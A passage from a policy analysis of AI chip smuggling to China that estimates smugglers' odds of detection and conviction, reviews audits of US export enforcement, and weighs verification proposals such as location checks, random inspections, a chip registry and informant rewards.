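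No case in the table involves a scheme that allegedly began after August 2025, but it is too early to know whether the arrests deterred later smuggling. A scheme that started in September 2025 would be 15 months old in December 2026, and in four of the six cases, charges came more than two years after the scheme allegedly began. Schemes that began in late 2025 or 2026 may not lead to charges until 2028 or later.

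Estimates of the total flow do not show whether the arrests deterred smuggling either. Epoch AI's central estimate rose from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, the year in which the Singapore, ALX, Hao Global and Janford cases became public. But the American restriction on the H20 in April 2025 gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers, and better chips became available, so smuggling might have risen even more without the arrests.

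### Why a list of caught smugglers cannot show deterrence

The number of cases depends on how many people smuggle and how many of them the authorities find. Suppose 100 schemes operate in one year and investigators uncover 10% of them. The next year they uncover 20%, and half of the smugglers quit because of the higher risk. Prosecutors have ten cases in each year, although smuggling has fallen by half. They would also have ten cases if the number of schemes had doubled to 200 and investigators had uncovered only 5%. The number of prosecutions can therefore hold steady whether smuggling falls, rises or stays the same.

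Miller faced the same problem with cartels, but had 20 years of cases, with a change in leniency policy near the middle. The American chip cases cover about 16 months, during which the government also allowed sales of the H200 and introduced new licence requirements in Southeast Asia. Any change in the number of cases would therefore have several possible causes.

Caught smugglers also differ from the rest because people who ship more often are more likely to be caught. If each shipment has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, someone who makes 20 shipments has a 64% chance of being caught, compared with 5% for someone who makes only one. If there were equal numbers of both, more than nine in ten of those caught would be the repeat smugglers. Someone reading their court files could easily conclude that smugglers usually carry on for years, even though half stopped after one shipment.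 Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier transactions. Investigators could therefore uncover a quarter of smuggled computing power even if they found far fewer than a quarter of the smugglers.

American jurisdiction also affects which cases are prosecuted. ALX, Hao Global, Janford and EarthMade were all companies in the United States, where agents could search offices and arrest the owners. A reseller in Malaysia that buys servers lawfully and sends them to China through local freight agents is harder for those agents to investigate. The many American shell companies in the record are therefore not proof that most smuggling begins with one.

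Smugglers may also use more varied methods than those seen in the prosecuted cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds that shell companies and false paperwork recur in four federal cases. This may be the usual method, but investigators who have found one false invoice also know to look for others. They could miss a buyer who uses a real data centre and genuine contracts and later moves the servers out.

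The cases also can't show how smugglers respond to severe punishment. Every dated shipment in the table was made before the end of 2025, and no court seems to have sentenced anyone in these cases before 2026, so the smugglers could look up the legal maximum but had no AI chip sentences to learn from. If the sentence of a year and a day imposed in June 2026 makes dealers more willing to take risks, or a long sentence for Sun makes them less willing, the effect will appear in shipments that prosecutors haven't discovered yet.

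Cooperating defendants might help explain how smugglers judge their risks. Investigators could ask Hsu how likely he thought arrest was, which cases he had heard about and whether he ever turned down an order. But Hsu chose to smuggle, so to learn about deterrence, researchers would also need to interview resellers who refused similar offers. They could ask whether those resellers feared prison, the loss of Nvidia's supply or an inspection, or would have refused anyway.

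## How likely a smuggler is to be caught today

Nobody has measured how likely an AI chip smuggler is to be convicted. A smuggler is convicted only if somebody notices the scheme, officials investigate it, prosecutors bring charges, the smuggler is within reach of a court, and the court finds them guilty. The chance that officials seize the servers before delivery is separate, and it matters more than the chance of conviction to a broker who has already paid for them.

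### What the 25% detection rate measures

The usual figure for the first step comes from Epoch AI, which assumes in its model that 10% to 80% of diverted computing power has come to light, with a median of about 25%. A note to the same study gives the range as 10% to 60%, so the upper end is especially uncertain.

Epoch AI based these numbers partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, not on chip cases. It considered these crimes closer comparisons than drug smuggling. It also set the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The comparison with fraud is reasonable because diversion also leaves invoices and bank transfers, but many of these records are in Malaysia, Hong Kong or China, whereas a tax office can demand records from people in its own country.

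Detection here includes press reports as well as indictments. The broker who calls himself William counts as detected, although Epoch AI mentions no charge against him. Detection can also come long after delivery, as in the EarthMade case, which was not yet on Epoch AI's list in April 2026. So the detected share of old shipments can keep rising, and someone who smuggled chips in 2024 may still be caught.

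The rate says nothing about interdiction, because Epoch AI left failed attempts out of its database. It doesn't measure punishment either.

### From computing power to people

Cases that cover a quarter of the computing power don't necessarily cover a quarter of the smugglers, because cases vary widely in size. Epoch AI lists 12 cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of them, and the other ten cases average a little under 3,000 each.

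Epoch AI's median estimate is that 530,000 H100-equivalents have been diverted. If a quarter of those have been discovered, about 400,000 have not. If the undiscovered schemes are about as large as the ten smaller known ones, there would be roughly 140 undiscovered schemes, and the 12 known cases would be about 8% of the total.

This 8% is very uncertain. The same calculation gives about 3% if the detection rate for computing power is 10%, and about 50% if it is 80%. The estimate also depends on the size of the hidden schemes. If they averaged 10,000 H100-equivalents, there would be only about 40 of them, and the authorities or the press would have found nearly a quarter of all schemes.

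The table follows a participant in one scheme through the remaining steps. Several values are guesses, because no agency publishes the data.

| Step | Evidence | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody discovers the scheme | Calculation from Epoch AI's medians | 8% |
| Officials investigate and prosecutors charge somebody | About six of the 12 listed cases appear to have led to charges | 50% |
| The participant is among those charged | No data | 30% |
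| The accused is within reach | 15 of at least 17 people charged in the American cases are not known to be at large | 90% |
| The court convicts | Too few finished cases to estimate | 90% |

The second step combines investigation and charging because investigations that end without charges rarely become public. The 50% is probably too high, since an indictment is one of the main ways a case gets onto Epoch AI's list. The 90% for reach is also inflated, because prosecutors have less reason to charge people they can't arrest.

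Multiplying the five values gives the participant about a 1% chance of conviction. The chance is about 3% for an organiser in the United States, whom prosecutors would almost certainly charge if they charged anyone. It is about 0.2% for a broker in Shenzhen who has a 5% chance of ever coming within reach of US authorities, even if prosecutors are sure to name him in any charges they bring.

The risk may be far higher in a very large scheme, because tens of thousands of missing chips are hard to explain. If such a scheme has a 50% chance of discovery and the other values stay the same, an organiser within reach has about a 20% chance of conviction. All these figures cover the whole life of a scheme, so the risk from any one shipment is smaller.

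The hypothetical salesperson at a server maker, whose break-even probability was 1.6%, should therefore refuse to help organise a large diversion. A salesperson who agrees to help probably either expects much more than a $50,000 bonus or underestimates the risk.

### The chance of losing a shipment

The hypothetical broker ships if he thinks his risk of being caught before delivery is below 29%. The public record suggests that the real risk is far lower. All the chips smuggled through 2025 would be worth about $12 billion, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the quantity and the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. The largest known seizure, in Operation Gatekeeper, was a little over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, about 0.4% of that total.

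This figure is a rough lower bound, because officials do not announce every seizure and BIS also put an unknown number of Supermicro servers on hold. But even if the authorities stopped ten times as much, smugglers would lose only about 4% of their goods.

National enforcement figures don't show how likely an AI chip smuggler is to be caught. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. BIS does not say how many contained AI chips or how many similar shipments got through. It also counts 65 criminal convictions of people and companies, but the first few on its list include a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy, gun trafficking to Mexico and false papers for stolen vehicles. BIS investigations led to 162 indictments in calendar 2025, up from 112 the year before, but that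 doesn't show that an individual chip smuggler's risk rose by the same proportion.

### Inspections abroad

BIS finds out what happened to exported goods mainly through end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that the goods are in the place and with the recipient the exporter named. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Officers based at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them.

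All but 54 of the checks took place after shipment, when diverted servers may already be in China. The checks also cover every kind of controlled product, and BIS does not report how many involved AI chips.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks on 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about seven checks per 100,000 exports. The annual number of checks ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

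The relevant measure of a chip smuggler's risk of inspection is the share of AI servers in Southeast Asia that officials visit, which BIS does not publish. The rate of seven in 100,000 is not a good substitute. In response to a related audit, BIS objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or pose little danger. Export records are also more likely to list a smuggled server's destination as Malaysia than as China.

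### How BIS chooses checks and follows them up

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's other recent audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), concerned Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, but it describes the system BIS also uses for chips. Auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the checks. Most did not say they used the agency's guidelines for picking high-risk shipments, and one was not familiar with them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment.

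The specialists used manual searches and spreadsheets to go through millions of shipping records. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". The case-management system could not automatically flag suspicious shipments or combine data from several sources. Specialists learned of changes to the export rules, including the October 2022 chip controls, by email.

Poor selection of shipments to inspect lowers the chance of detection, even when the number of inspections stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shipments are diverted and officials can inspect 20. If they choose at random, they should find one diverted shipment on average. If their red flags make a diverted shipment five times as likely to be chosen as a lawful one, they should find about four.

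Inspectors' results did not always lead to further action. A check can end in a favorable rating, an unfavorable rating if the officer finds signs of a violation, or an unverified rating if the officer cannot complete the check. Of 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus, 38 were unfavorable and 94 unverified, together almost 20%. BIS cites this rate as evidence that the checks work. The checks did find suspicious companies, but specialists chose the targets, so the rate does not show how common violations are.

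Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks produced no investigative lead, the first step towards a case. BIS is supposed to put the parties to an unverified check on an internal watch list within days, so that officials look harder at their later licence applications. It took more than a year to list them in 23 of the 94 cases and had not listed them at all in 15. A company that ignored an inspector's request could therefore go months without extra scrutiny. BIS blamed the delays on a heavy workload during the expansion of sanctions on Russia.

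The audit of China and Hong Kong found similar failures. Of the 642 approved checks, 99 were still open after months or years. Nobody had ever carried out 23 of those, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 were overdue for closure, half of them by more than a year. As a result, specialists failed to open investigative leads in five cases and left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the software could not notify anyone that a check was overdue.

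BIS disagreed with the inspector general's conclusion that its enforcement for China was inadequate, noting that end-use checks are only one of its methods. The objection is fair, because the chip prosecutions also relied on witnesses, shipping records and undercover work. But BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit, and in 2020 the auditors had already found some of the same weaknesses in how it selected and recorded checks. Fixing these weaknesses would cost less than fixing the shortage of inspectors, and would make punishment more certain without additional inspections.

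### Staff and money

Few people carry out end-use checks abroad. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers overseas, supported by one analyst and two agents who travelled from the United States. BIS conducted almost 1,500 checks a year in that period. If the officers carried out 88% of them, as they did in 2025, each averaged about 120 a year. By 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, according to testimony by the head of the agency (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

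BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But more than half of BIS's 182 new positions went to an office that protects communications technology supply chains. Enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247, and end-use checks grew at roughly the same rate, increasing by 46% between 2013 and 2023. About 9% of positions across BIS were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

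GAO also found that BIS had made no comprehensive long-term staffing plan since 2016. The agency tracked how many checks and other tasks it completed, but these figures didn't include how long each task took or how many people it required. BIS said it had used a model to estimate its needs in 2024 but did not give GAO the model. This makes it hard to judge how many more smugglers a given number of additional agents would catch.

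David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the agency's resources were spread thin. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), he said that violators exploit the agency's "limited numbers" by diverting more goods and using more complex networks. He gave no data for this, and he was asking for more money and higher penalties. But the claim is plausible, and the staffing figures and the backlog of checks are consistent with it.

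In July, Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. If so, a shortage of investigators may limit enforcement more than a failure to notice suspicious shipments. Suppose BIS receives 200 credible leads a year and can investigate 100. A new source that raised the total to 300 would not increase the number of investigations, though it would let agents choose better ones. Doubling the number of investigators would let BIS pursue all 200 of its existing leads.

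Congress has provided more money, but less than the administration requested. The enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025, and the president requested 123% more for 2026. Congress provided $122 million, an increase about a third as large as he requested. For 2027, the administration asked for $301 million, enough to raise the unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the request includes 290 new agents.

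Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the investment would pay for itself through fines. An agency that has to earn back its budget this way has a reason to pursue companies that can pay, which may not be the best way to catch the shell companies and brokers who move chips.

Committees in both chambers favor a large increase. The House bill would give BIS as a whole $450 million, $215 million more than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 in May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

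Neither bill had become law by early December. A temporary measure funds the government until 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress will most likely pass another, lasting until February or March. Such measures generally keep agencies at existing funding levels, so BIS may have to wait months for the increase, if it comes at all.

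Any effect on convictions would take longer. According to the inspector general, BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case. During the audit period, BIS opened 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus and closed only seven. Many cases that agents open in 2027 may therefore still be open in 2031, although inspections and seizures could increase much sooner.

### What smugglers know about the risk

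No one has surveyed smugglers about how likely they think they are to be caught, but their prices give a rough upper limit on their estimates. In the deal where $180 million worth of chips resold for $230 million, a risk-neutral dealer who paid the maker's price and stood to lose only the goods would accept if he put the chance of losing them anywhere below 50/230, or about 22%. Several middlemen usually share the markup and have other costs to cover, so they probably thought the risk was well below that limit.

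An experienced dealer knows how many of his own shipments arrived and may hear about other dealers' losses. He is less likely to know about an investigation that has not become public. He may therefore judge the chance of seizure fairly well but underestimate the chance that agents will arrest him two years later. A newcomer has little information except news reports, which cover arrests far more often than successful deliveries, so he may overestimate both risks.

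Publicity in 2026, especially about the Supermicro case, probably made the risk of being caught more visible. Epoch AI suggested in April that the disruption of several major operations might reduce the flow of smuggled chips. But the inspector general's audits, published in May and June, showed any reader how few checks BIS makes and how often it fails to follow them up.

If publicity doubled everyone's estimate of the chance of being caught, it would deter some people but not others. An employee whose estimate rose from 1% to 2% would refuse the order, because 2% is above the employee's threshold of 1.6%. A broker whose estimate rose from 4% to 8% would still ship, because his threshold is 29%.

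Some smugglers may instead split their business into smaller schemes. Moving 80,000 chips through 40 front companies would cost more than using one large customer, but if the authorities discovered one company, they would expose only 2,000 chips, provided the others had separate records and staff. The authorities could then detect a smaller share of smuggled computing power even if they caught more people.

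## Ways to make detection likelier

Once a server leaves the seller, BIS usually learns where it went only if someone visits the site or reports what happened. Proposals to change this include software that checks a chip's location and cash rewards for people who report diversion. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten methods that they think could be in place within about a year. They rate three as highly effective: on-site inspections, random requests to return chips, and location checks based on how quickly a chip replies. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests against smugglers.

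### Location checks by reply time

In a location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip covers at most about 2,000 km, and the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

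A landmark in Singapore could therefore easily be used to distinguish a Malaysian data centre from a Chinese one. A chip in Johor, across the strait, should reply within a few milliseconds. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and at least 17 even over a radio link at the speed of light. The test is less decisive near China's border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came in well under two milliseconds, and the chip's processing might take up much of that time.

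Smugglers can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away, which doesn't help them if the rule requires the chip to prove it is nearby. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore doesn't help either, because the relay still has to wait for a signature from the chip in China. Avellar and Grunewald describe two better tricks. A fast private line could mislead a verifier who estimates distance from ordinary internet delays instead of the physical limit on signal speed, and someone who took control of a landmark could report false times.

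A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also have an ordinary computer in Singapore respond in place of a chip in China. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that verification hardware should reveal tampering but need not be tamper-proof. This standard seems reasonable for commercial smuggling, since opening thousands of chips to copy their keys would be expensive and an inspector could look for the damage.

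The easiest way to evade the check is to disconnect the chip, which can work in a Chinese data centre without ever contacting a landmark. The check is therefore useful only if somebody has to explain why a chip has stopped replying. Suppose a company has registered 1,000 chips at a site in Malaysia and 300 of them stop replying for a month. They may be broken, switched off or in China, but an inspector knows which site to visit and which serial numbers to ask for.

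Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The highest yearly figure is about a tenth of what Congress gave BIS for enforcement in 2026. But the method can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips reply only after somebody installs and connects them. Hao Global's chips, for example, apparently never reached the customers named on the paperwork. A deadline for the first reply would have revealed that they were missing, though possibly after they had arrived in China.

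Location checks mainly raise the chance that somebody discovers a scheme. If that chance rose to 40%, from the earlier estimate of 8%, and the later steps stayed the same, a participant's chance of conviction would rise from about 1% to 5%, well above the 1.6% threshold for the hypothetical salesperson. But BIS already has more leads than it can investigate, so unless it hired more agents, the share of discovered schemes that led to charges would probably fall.

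### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers track their chips' performance across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Customers could choose whether to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

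Nvidia's location-tracking tool covers more than 100,000 chips and combines server data with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved far more chips than that, 280,000, in 2025 alone. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). This gives companies that depend on Nvidia for their next order a strong reason to comply, but it doesn't deter a front company that plans to disappear after one order and may never claim to be a cloud company.

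Nvidia could introduce this requirement without waiting for Congress, but could also relax it. Nvidia loses a customer whenever it acts on a bad result, so the government would need access to the data to know whether the company was following up.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including location checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America also lists company statements among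 the options.

The Act's effect would therefore depend heavily on what Commerce chose, because a signed reply from a chip is hard to forge, but a front company could write a false statement in minutes. The committee's text also applies when someone re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. An older chip might thus come under the Act when it next changed hands, but a smuggler who sold it secretly would not report the transfer.

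Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House committee passed it unanimously. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports in November (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

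Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though it had not by early December. If the president signs it that month and the committee's deadline is unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

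### Objections to location checks

Some critics doubt that location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this, Newsroom America reports. Stronger evidence comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who report a working but rudimentary prototype on H100s, and from Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use a tool based partly on signal delays. It is therefore hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though nobody has shown how well they work against a determined smuggler.

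False alarms are a more serious problem. If landmarks checked a million chips and 1% were offline on a given day for ordinary reasons, 10,000 would fail to reply, more than any agency could investigate. An agency could instead look for cases where many of one owner's chips stop replying for a long time, but smugglers could stay below the threshold by removing a few servers at a time.

Another worry is that hackers or foreign governments could abuse a feature built into every chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would create dangerous vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a location check doesn't need one. The chip only has to sign a random number, and advanced chips already have keys for proving their identity, according to Avellar and Grunewald. New software can still contain mistakes,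 so outside experts should be able to examine it before millions of chips depend on it.

Customers may also object to revealing where they keep their chips and how heavily they use them. A delay check gives only an approximate location, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as not invasive. Fleet Intelligence also records performance, which a competitor might find valuable. The government doesn't need performance data to learn whether a chip is in Malaysia, so a rule could require only the location check.

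Ansari compares 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the more ambitious ones are much further off. A chip that counted its own computations could take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Location checks could start sooner because a software update may be enough for some existing chips. But the owner has to install the update, so it would not help locate chips already smuggled to China.

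### Inspecting servers at random

An inspector can find a large diversion by checking a small random sample of servers. If a share m of the servers is missing and the inspector asks to see n servers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − m)^n. When 10% are missing, 20 checks will reveal a missing server about 88% of the time. That chance is almost the same whether the site has 1,000 servers or 100,000, so inspecting a huge data centre need not take much longer than inspecting a modest one.

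Small diversions are harder to find. If 2% of the servers are missing, an inspector who makes 20 checks has about a one-in-three chance of finding a gap, and would need about 114 checks for a 90% chance. But 2% of a 1,000-server site is only 20 servers, so an operator who diverted that few would earn far less from smuggling.

The inspector must draw the sample from a list of servers that should be on site. An inspector who picks 20 racks while walking around can examine only the servers that are still there, so the sample can't reveal how many are gone. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show how many chips each buyer has received over time, not what is currently on site. Most companies don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS, but data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips must keep them and report twice a year. BIS could extend that duty to others.

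Even with a list, counting boxes is a weak test. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. If an operator has replaced 400 of 1,000 servers with convincing dummies, an inspector who counts them all will find nothing wrong, but one who picks five at random, turns them on and has their chips sign a random number has a 92% chance of finding a dummy.

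An operator who knows the date of a visit can borrow real servers from another site to show inspectors. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act is too weak for this reason and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Commerce could still choose unpredictable dates under the committee's wording. It could also inspect several of a company's sites on the same day, so that the company could not show the same servers at each one.

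On-site inspections are expensive, and foreign officials may refuse access or insist on advance notice. One hundred visits would equal only about 5% of the end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025, but the visits would need people trained to test chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no such system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the data centre would have a reason to overlook problems, so BIS would do better to assign auditors itself and repeat some of their checks.

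Video inspections cost less than in-person ones, but an operator could show a recording or an AI-generated scene. The auditor can make this harder by asking staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras that record each other would make tampering harder, but smugglers might still move servers through a part of the building that no camera covers.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald take up from an earlier CNAS paper. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. If 10% of a company's chips were missing and BIS requested one a month, it would have a 72% chance of requesting a missing one within a year.

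Avellar and Grunewald say this would be a small burden compared with normal repairs. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine for every 2,000. But operators can usually schedule repairs, whereas a two-day deadline might interrupt a customer's work. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number or a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

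Inspectors can find that servers are missing but not where they went. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on visits to particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began combining inspections with other information about each country. Chip inspectors would also need sales and shipping records to trace missing servers to a buyer.

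### A registry of chips and resales

Random checks, return requests and location checks all depend on knowing who is supposed to have each chip. A registry would list each chip's serial number, current owner and site, and sellers would have to report every resale. BIS could then ask the last registered owner to produce the chip. This would make it easier to identify whom to charge, which is often difficult after several middlemen have handled a shipment.

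A registry could also reveal lies that no single company's records would show. The same serial number might appear at two sites, or a small reseller might own thousands of chips that no data centre had received. An owner might also claim that missing chips had broken. At the replacement rate in the study of A100s and H100s, a company with 2,000 chips should replace about nine a year, so if it reported 200 broken, BIS could demand to see them.

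A smuggler would probably respond by registering a sale to a front company and then letting that company disappear. The registry would identify the last seller who reported truthfully, but if that seller had no reason to suspect the buyer, BIS might have nobody to punish. Requiring the new owner to confirm the purchase and show that the chips are at a real site, for example through a location check, would make this harder.

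BIS has no such registry now. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could create one, but including resales abroad would require cooperation from foreign companies and governments. Nvidia and the server makers could supply the serial numbers of chips they have already sold and the names of the first buyers. Many of those chips have changed hands since, and owners who bought smuggled ones would have a strong reason not to register them. New sales would be much easier to cover, so a registry would do more to prevent future diversion than to find the chips already missing.

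### Trade and company records

Officials could find some diversion in existing records. C4ADS and SemiAnalysis searched trade records for their studies, and BIS could do the same every week and send inspectors to the companies that stand out. This would use BIS's few inspectors more effectively than the manual searches its specialists described to auditors.

Comparing a shipment's weight with its value can also help detect smuggling. A pallet of AI servers is worth far more per kilogram than a pallet of cable adapters. If an exporter declares adapters but insures the pallet for $2 million, customs officers have a reason to open it before it leaves. Freight companies may not know what a pallet is worth, so this test would require combining their records with those of insurers or banks.

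Company registers can show that a buyer is only a few months old or shares directors with a firm on the Entity List. Commercial software can automate these checks, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that incomplete data may hide a complicated ownership structure. They also propose tracing a random sample of chips through every invoice and shipping document from the manufacturer to the data centre. The sample has to be small because the few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world.

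Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks alone as low, because smugglers can forge the papers. Smugglers who learn what the software looks for can also buy older companies, split large orders or understate values. The searches are still cheap and cover past shipments, so they are a good way to decide where to inspect, even if they rarely prove a crime.

### Rewards for informants

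Insiders may know about a diversion long before an inspector visits. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would have BIS pay people who report export-control violations. Its model is the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. When a tip leads to a case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the informant 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The chip bill would pay the same share. The Act is not among the three bills that leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill.

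If a company paid a $20 million fine, the informant would receive $2 million to $6 million, at least 40 times the hypothetical salesperson's $50,000 bonus. A reward could also deter people who would never report a scheme themselves, because anyone else who knew about it might. Suppose ten people know about a scheme and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 26%. If rewards double each person's chance to 6%, the chance of at least one report rises to 46%.

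There is some evidence that informants help the SEC. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that in cases involving employee whistleblowers, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were larger and prison sentences were longer. The whistleblowers may not have caused these differences, since employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of paying informants.

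Berger and Lee (2022) tested for deterrence more directly in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* They compared firms newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by the SEC programme with firms already exposed to them under state laws. Accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed firms relative to the others. This is encouraging evidence that rewards could deter smuggling by large companies such as server makers, which have many employees and enough money to pay a fine.

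The evidence for whistleblower rewards is much weaker for shell companies. If the reward is a share of the penalty BIS collects, a freight agent who knows about a front company with no assets has no financial reason to report it, because BIS would collect nothing. Paying a share of the value of seized chips would solve this. A 10% reward for helping to seize $50 million worth of servers would be $5 million, even if the owner had no other assets. It would also encourage people to report before the servers left, because a late tip would earn them less.

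Smugglers could respond by telling fewer people or dividing the work so that nobody saw the whole scheme. Some would pay employees to stay quiet. These precautions cost money and make large schemes harder to run. A warehouse worker in Malaysia may also fear losing their job or being attacked, and American law offers little protection there. BIS would need a way to accept anonymous tips in local languages and enough staff to follow them up. The SEC receives thousands of tips a year and pays for only a small share of them.

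### Licences and help from transit countries

Under the November 2026 licence rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, refusing a licence stops a smuggler from getting the servers, which an end-use check after delivery cannot do. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers transfers within these countries. A Malaysian reseller may therefore need a licence to pass servers to another Malaysian company, even if the servers arrived before the rule. Smugglers won't apply for a licence, but they lose a source of supply when an honest reseller refuses to sell without one.

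Smugglers could exploit the exemption for companies with American headquarters. Hao Global and Janford were both American companies, and a similar firm could set up a branch in Malaysia and claim the exemption. The exporter would have to report the transaction, which would give BIS a record, but BIS would still have to notice that the American parent company had no real business.

Licensing also takes staff time and delays honest buyers. If officials approve most applications after a quick look at the paperwork, a good forgery will get through. Smugglers can also move orders to countries that the rule does not cover. The November rule is interim and open to public comment until mid-January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

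BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or lowering a country's status in the export-control system. These threats give a government a reason to investigate smugglers, but they may also discourage it from publishing what it finds. Promising faster licences to countries that share customs records and admit inspectors would make cooperation more attractive.

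Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. The trade figures suggest that undeclared shipments continued into 2026, so the permit rule has probably not stopped them. But it gives Malaysian officials a local offence to investigate, as Singapore's fraud law does for officials there.

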